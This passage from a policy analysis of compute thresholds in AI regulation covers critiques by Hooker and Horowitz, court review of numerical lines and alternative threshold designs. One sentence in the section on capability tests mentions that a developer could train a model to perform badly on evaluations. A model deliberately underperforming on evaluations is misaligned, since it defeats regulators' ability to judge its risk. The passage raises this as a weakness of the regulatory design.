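Yet 10^26 would not meet the study's own target for long. Epoch AI's median projection has the number of notable models above 10^26 rising from 10 to 30 during 2026 and passing 20 around August. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models to be four times the upper end of the target by the end of 2028. The study recommended 10^26 mainly to limit the workload, so by the same reasoning the Commission would then need to raise the threshold again.

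Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from any model between 10^25 and 10^26, however capable better algorithms had made it. Erben and colleagues accept that a capability first seen in the largest models will later appear in smaller ones. They would deal with this through other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it would also bring in many older models. Their recommendation to raise the threshold makes sense for learning early about new capabilities, but a regulator that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability would need to lower it instead.

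### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics usually object to more than the choice of number. In 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked of 10^26, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" ABC News reported that he also objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". He thought these limits rested on a mistaken belief that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research division, made the scientific case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage that Ansari quotes, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk.

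The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise a similar objection in *Beyond FLOPs*, pointing out that the EU and the United States chose different thresholds without explaining either. They argue that any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It may also distort research, since developers could stop training just below the threshold and release a model with more errors and biases than further training would have left. Governor Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

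Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold should only be a first filter that picks out a small group of models. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which safety measures they need. Heim and Koessler compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency handles contaminated sites, where a concentration above a set level leads to a fuller risk assessment. They also propose that the cruder a measurement is, the less burdensome and more easily reversible the duty attached to it should be.

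*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point by distinguishing process rules, which require a developer to register a model or document its risks, from substantive rules, which restrict what the developer may do with the model. A process rule that covers a developer by mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a substantive rule needs a careful comparison of costs and benefits. The paper concedes, however, that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

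This answers Horowitz's question for the existing laws. A company that needs more than 10^26 FLOP to cure cancer can still use them in California, as long as it publishes its safety plans and reports incidents. His question is a much stronger objection to the treaty proposals, some of which would prohibit the training run.

The reply is a weaker answer to Hooker's objection. The second stage tests only the models that the filter picks out, so it can clear a harmless one but can't find a dangerous one that the filter missed. If efficient training and longer inference allow smaller models to become dangerous, the filter will miss more of them each year, and a more precise threshold won't help. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for SB 1047, agreed that thresholds might not capture exactly what regulators want, but told ABC News that this was a poor argument for doing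 nothing.

### How courts review numerical lines

A developer could challenge a compute threshold in court as arbitrary, but judges have long accepted that some legal lines have no exact justification. American lawyers often cite Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages unless they fell due within five years, and the majority held this distinction unconstitutional. Holmes replied that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity somewhere, and that any exact point will look arbitrary on its own. He would have upheld the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark".

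Later American courts have treated numbers chosen by agencies in much the same way. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), a federal appeals court reviewed a rule that relaxed price controls on telephone companies once competitors had installed equipment in a set percentage of the companies' exchanges. The court upheld the percentages and said it would reject such numbers only if they were patently unreasonable and had no relationship to the problem.

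Agencies can still lose in court if their reasoning is bad. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), another appeals court accepted that the Federal Communications Commission could limit how many media outlets one company owned, but sent its numerical limits back for reconsideration. The judges found it irrational for the agency to assume that all outlets of the same type contributed equally to competition and diversity. A regulator that derives a threshold of 2.3 × 10^25 from a formula would likewise have to defend the formula, while a legislature that writes 10^25 into a statute has much less to explain.

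European courts ask whether lawmakers made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the maker of a manganese fuel additive challenged EU limits of 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The Court of Justice upheld the limits. It gave lawmakers broad discretion over complex and evolving technology, but required them to show they had considered the relevant facts.

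10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 would probably all meet these standards. The lack of a published calculation for 10^25 is a weakness under the European test, but the preamble to the AI Act explains why lawmakers used compute, and the Act lets developers contest the presumption for their own models. If the Commission changed the figure by delegated act, it would need to record its reasons, which it could base on the number of models and the growth in compute.

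Courts would look more closely at a decision against a particular developer. The AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so judges could examine for themselves whether training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. Measurement error is therefore a much bigger legal problem for the regulator that applies a threshold than for the legislature that sets it. Compute could still matter in court if the thresholds were repealed. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how judges and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even where no statute mentions it.

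### Alternatives to a fixed figure

Several changes to the design of a rule would make its exact threshold less important or easier to keep up to date.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold | The number of covered models keeps growing | One wrong estimate moves the threshold for everyone |
| Graded duties | A small difference in compute brings a large difference in duties | Regulators have more thresholds to enforce |
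| Second criterion | Compute is a crude proxy for risk | Better measures come later or are easier to manipulate |
| Designation below the threshold | Some capable models take little compute | Developers can't be sure whether the rules cover them |
| Scheduled revision | A fixed figure goes out of date | Developers may time their training around the reviews |

A relative threshold follows the largest training run, for example by staying one order of magnitude below it. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, close to the target that Erben and colleagues propose. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, also suggests dynamic thresholds.

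But a relative threshold makes measurement error more harmful. An error in the estimate for the largest training run affects every other model, whereas under a fixed threshold an error affects only the model that the analyst got wrong. If the regulator overestimates the largest run by a factor of three, 9.5 of the 60 invented models drop below the threshold. The largest runs often belong to the developers that publish least, and Erben and colleagues warn that a leading developer could also disclose figures strategically to influence the threshold. They suggest following the trend across several leading models, which would reduce both problems.

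Graded duties spread the consequences over several thresholds. For example, the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in effect since January 2025, has two levels. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, investors must notify the Treasury of certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The rule prohibits certain transactions above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if the system was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Three of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also have graded duties. An error at the lower level results in some paperwork. A developer close to the prohibited level has already been reporting to the regulator, so the regulator should have better records to judge by.

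A second criterion can cover what compute misses. California uses revenue to decide which developers have the most demanding duties, and New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from those above its thresholds for compute and cost. The AI Act lets the Commission consider other criteria, including the number of users, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The number of users is hard to know before release, so it can't replace an early filter.

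Capability tests track risk more closely than compute does, but they are easier to game. A developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on them, and small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. If a new method needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, each operation counts double. This would keep a threshold closer to a fixed level of capability, but the regulator would have to know how much each developer's methods had improved. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ too widely to be used for this.

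The European Commission can already designate a model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite this power as a reason the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. It is also the best available answer to Hooker's objection, because the Commission can use it for a small model that turns out to be dangerous. But someone has to notice the model first, and developers below the threshold have the fewest reporting duties. If the Commission used the power often, developers would also lose the main advantage of a numerical threshold, being able to work out in advance whether the rules apply to them.

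Scheduled revision is the simplest change. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient algorithms have become. A training run usually takes two to six months, so the threshold could change partway through one. To help developers plan, Erben and colleagues also want the regulator to publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall.

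Figures between powers of ten are also most useful when a threshold is revised often. Training compute roughly doubles in six months at the growth rate that Erben and colleagues use, so a regulator that wanted to keep pace would go from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 and then to 4 × 10^25. Each step is larger than a factor of 1.7, the point at which a change affects more models than factor-of-three uncertainty puts on the wrong side of the threshold. A regulator that used only powers of ten would have to wait a year and a half between changes, and by the end of each wait its threshold would be about ten times too low. The finer steps would be harder to agree on in a treaty, where each revision could reopen the negotiation (see "Round numbers as focal points in negotiation"), unless the parties wrote the schedule of increases into the original text.
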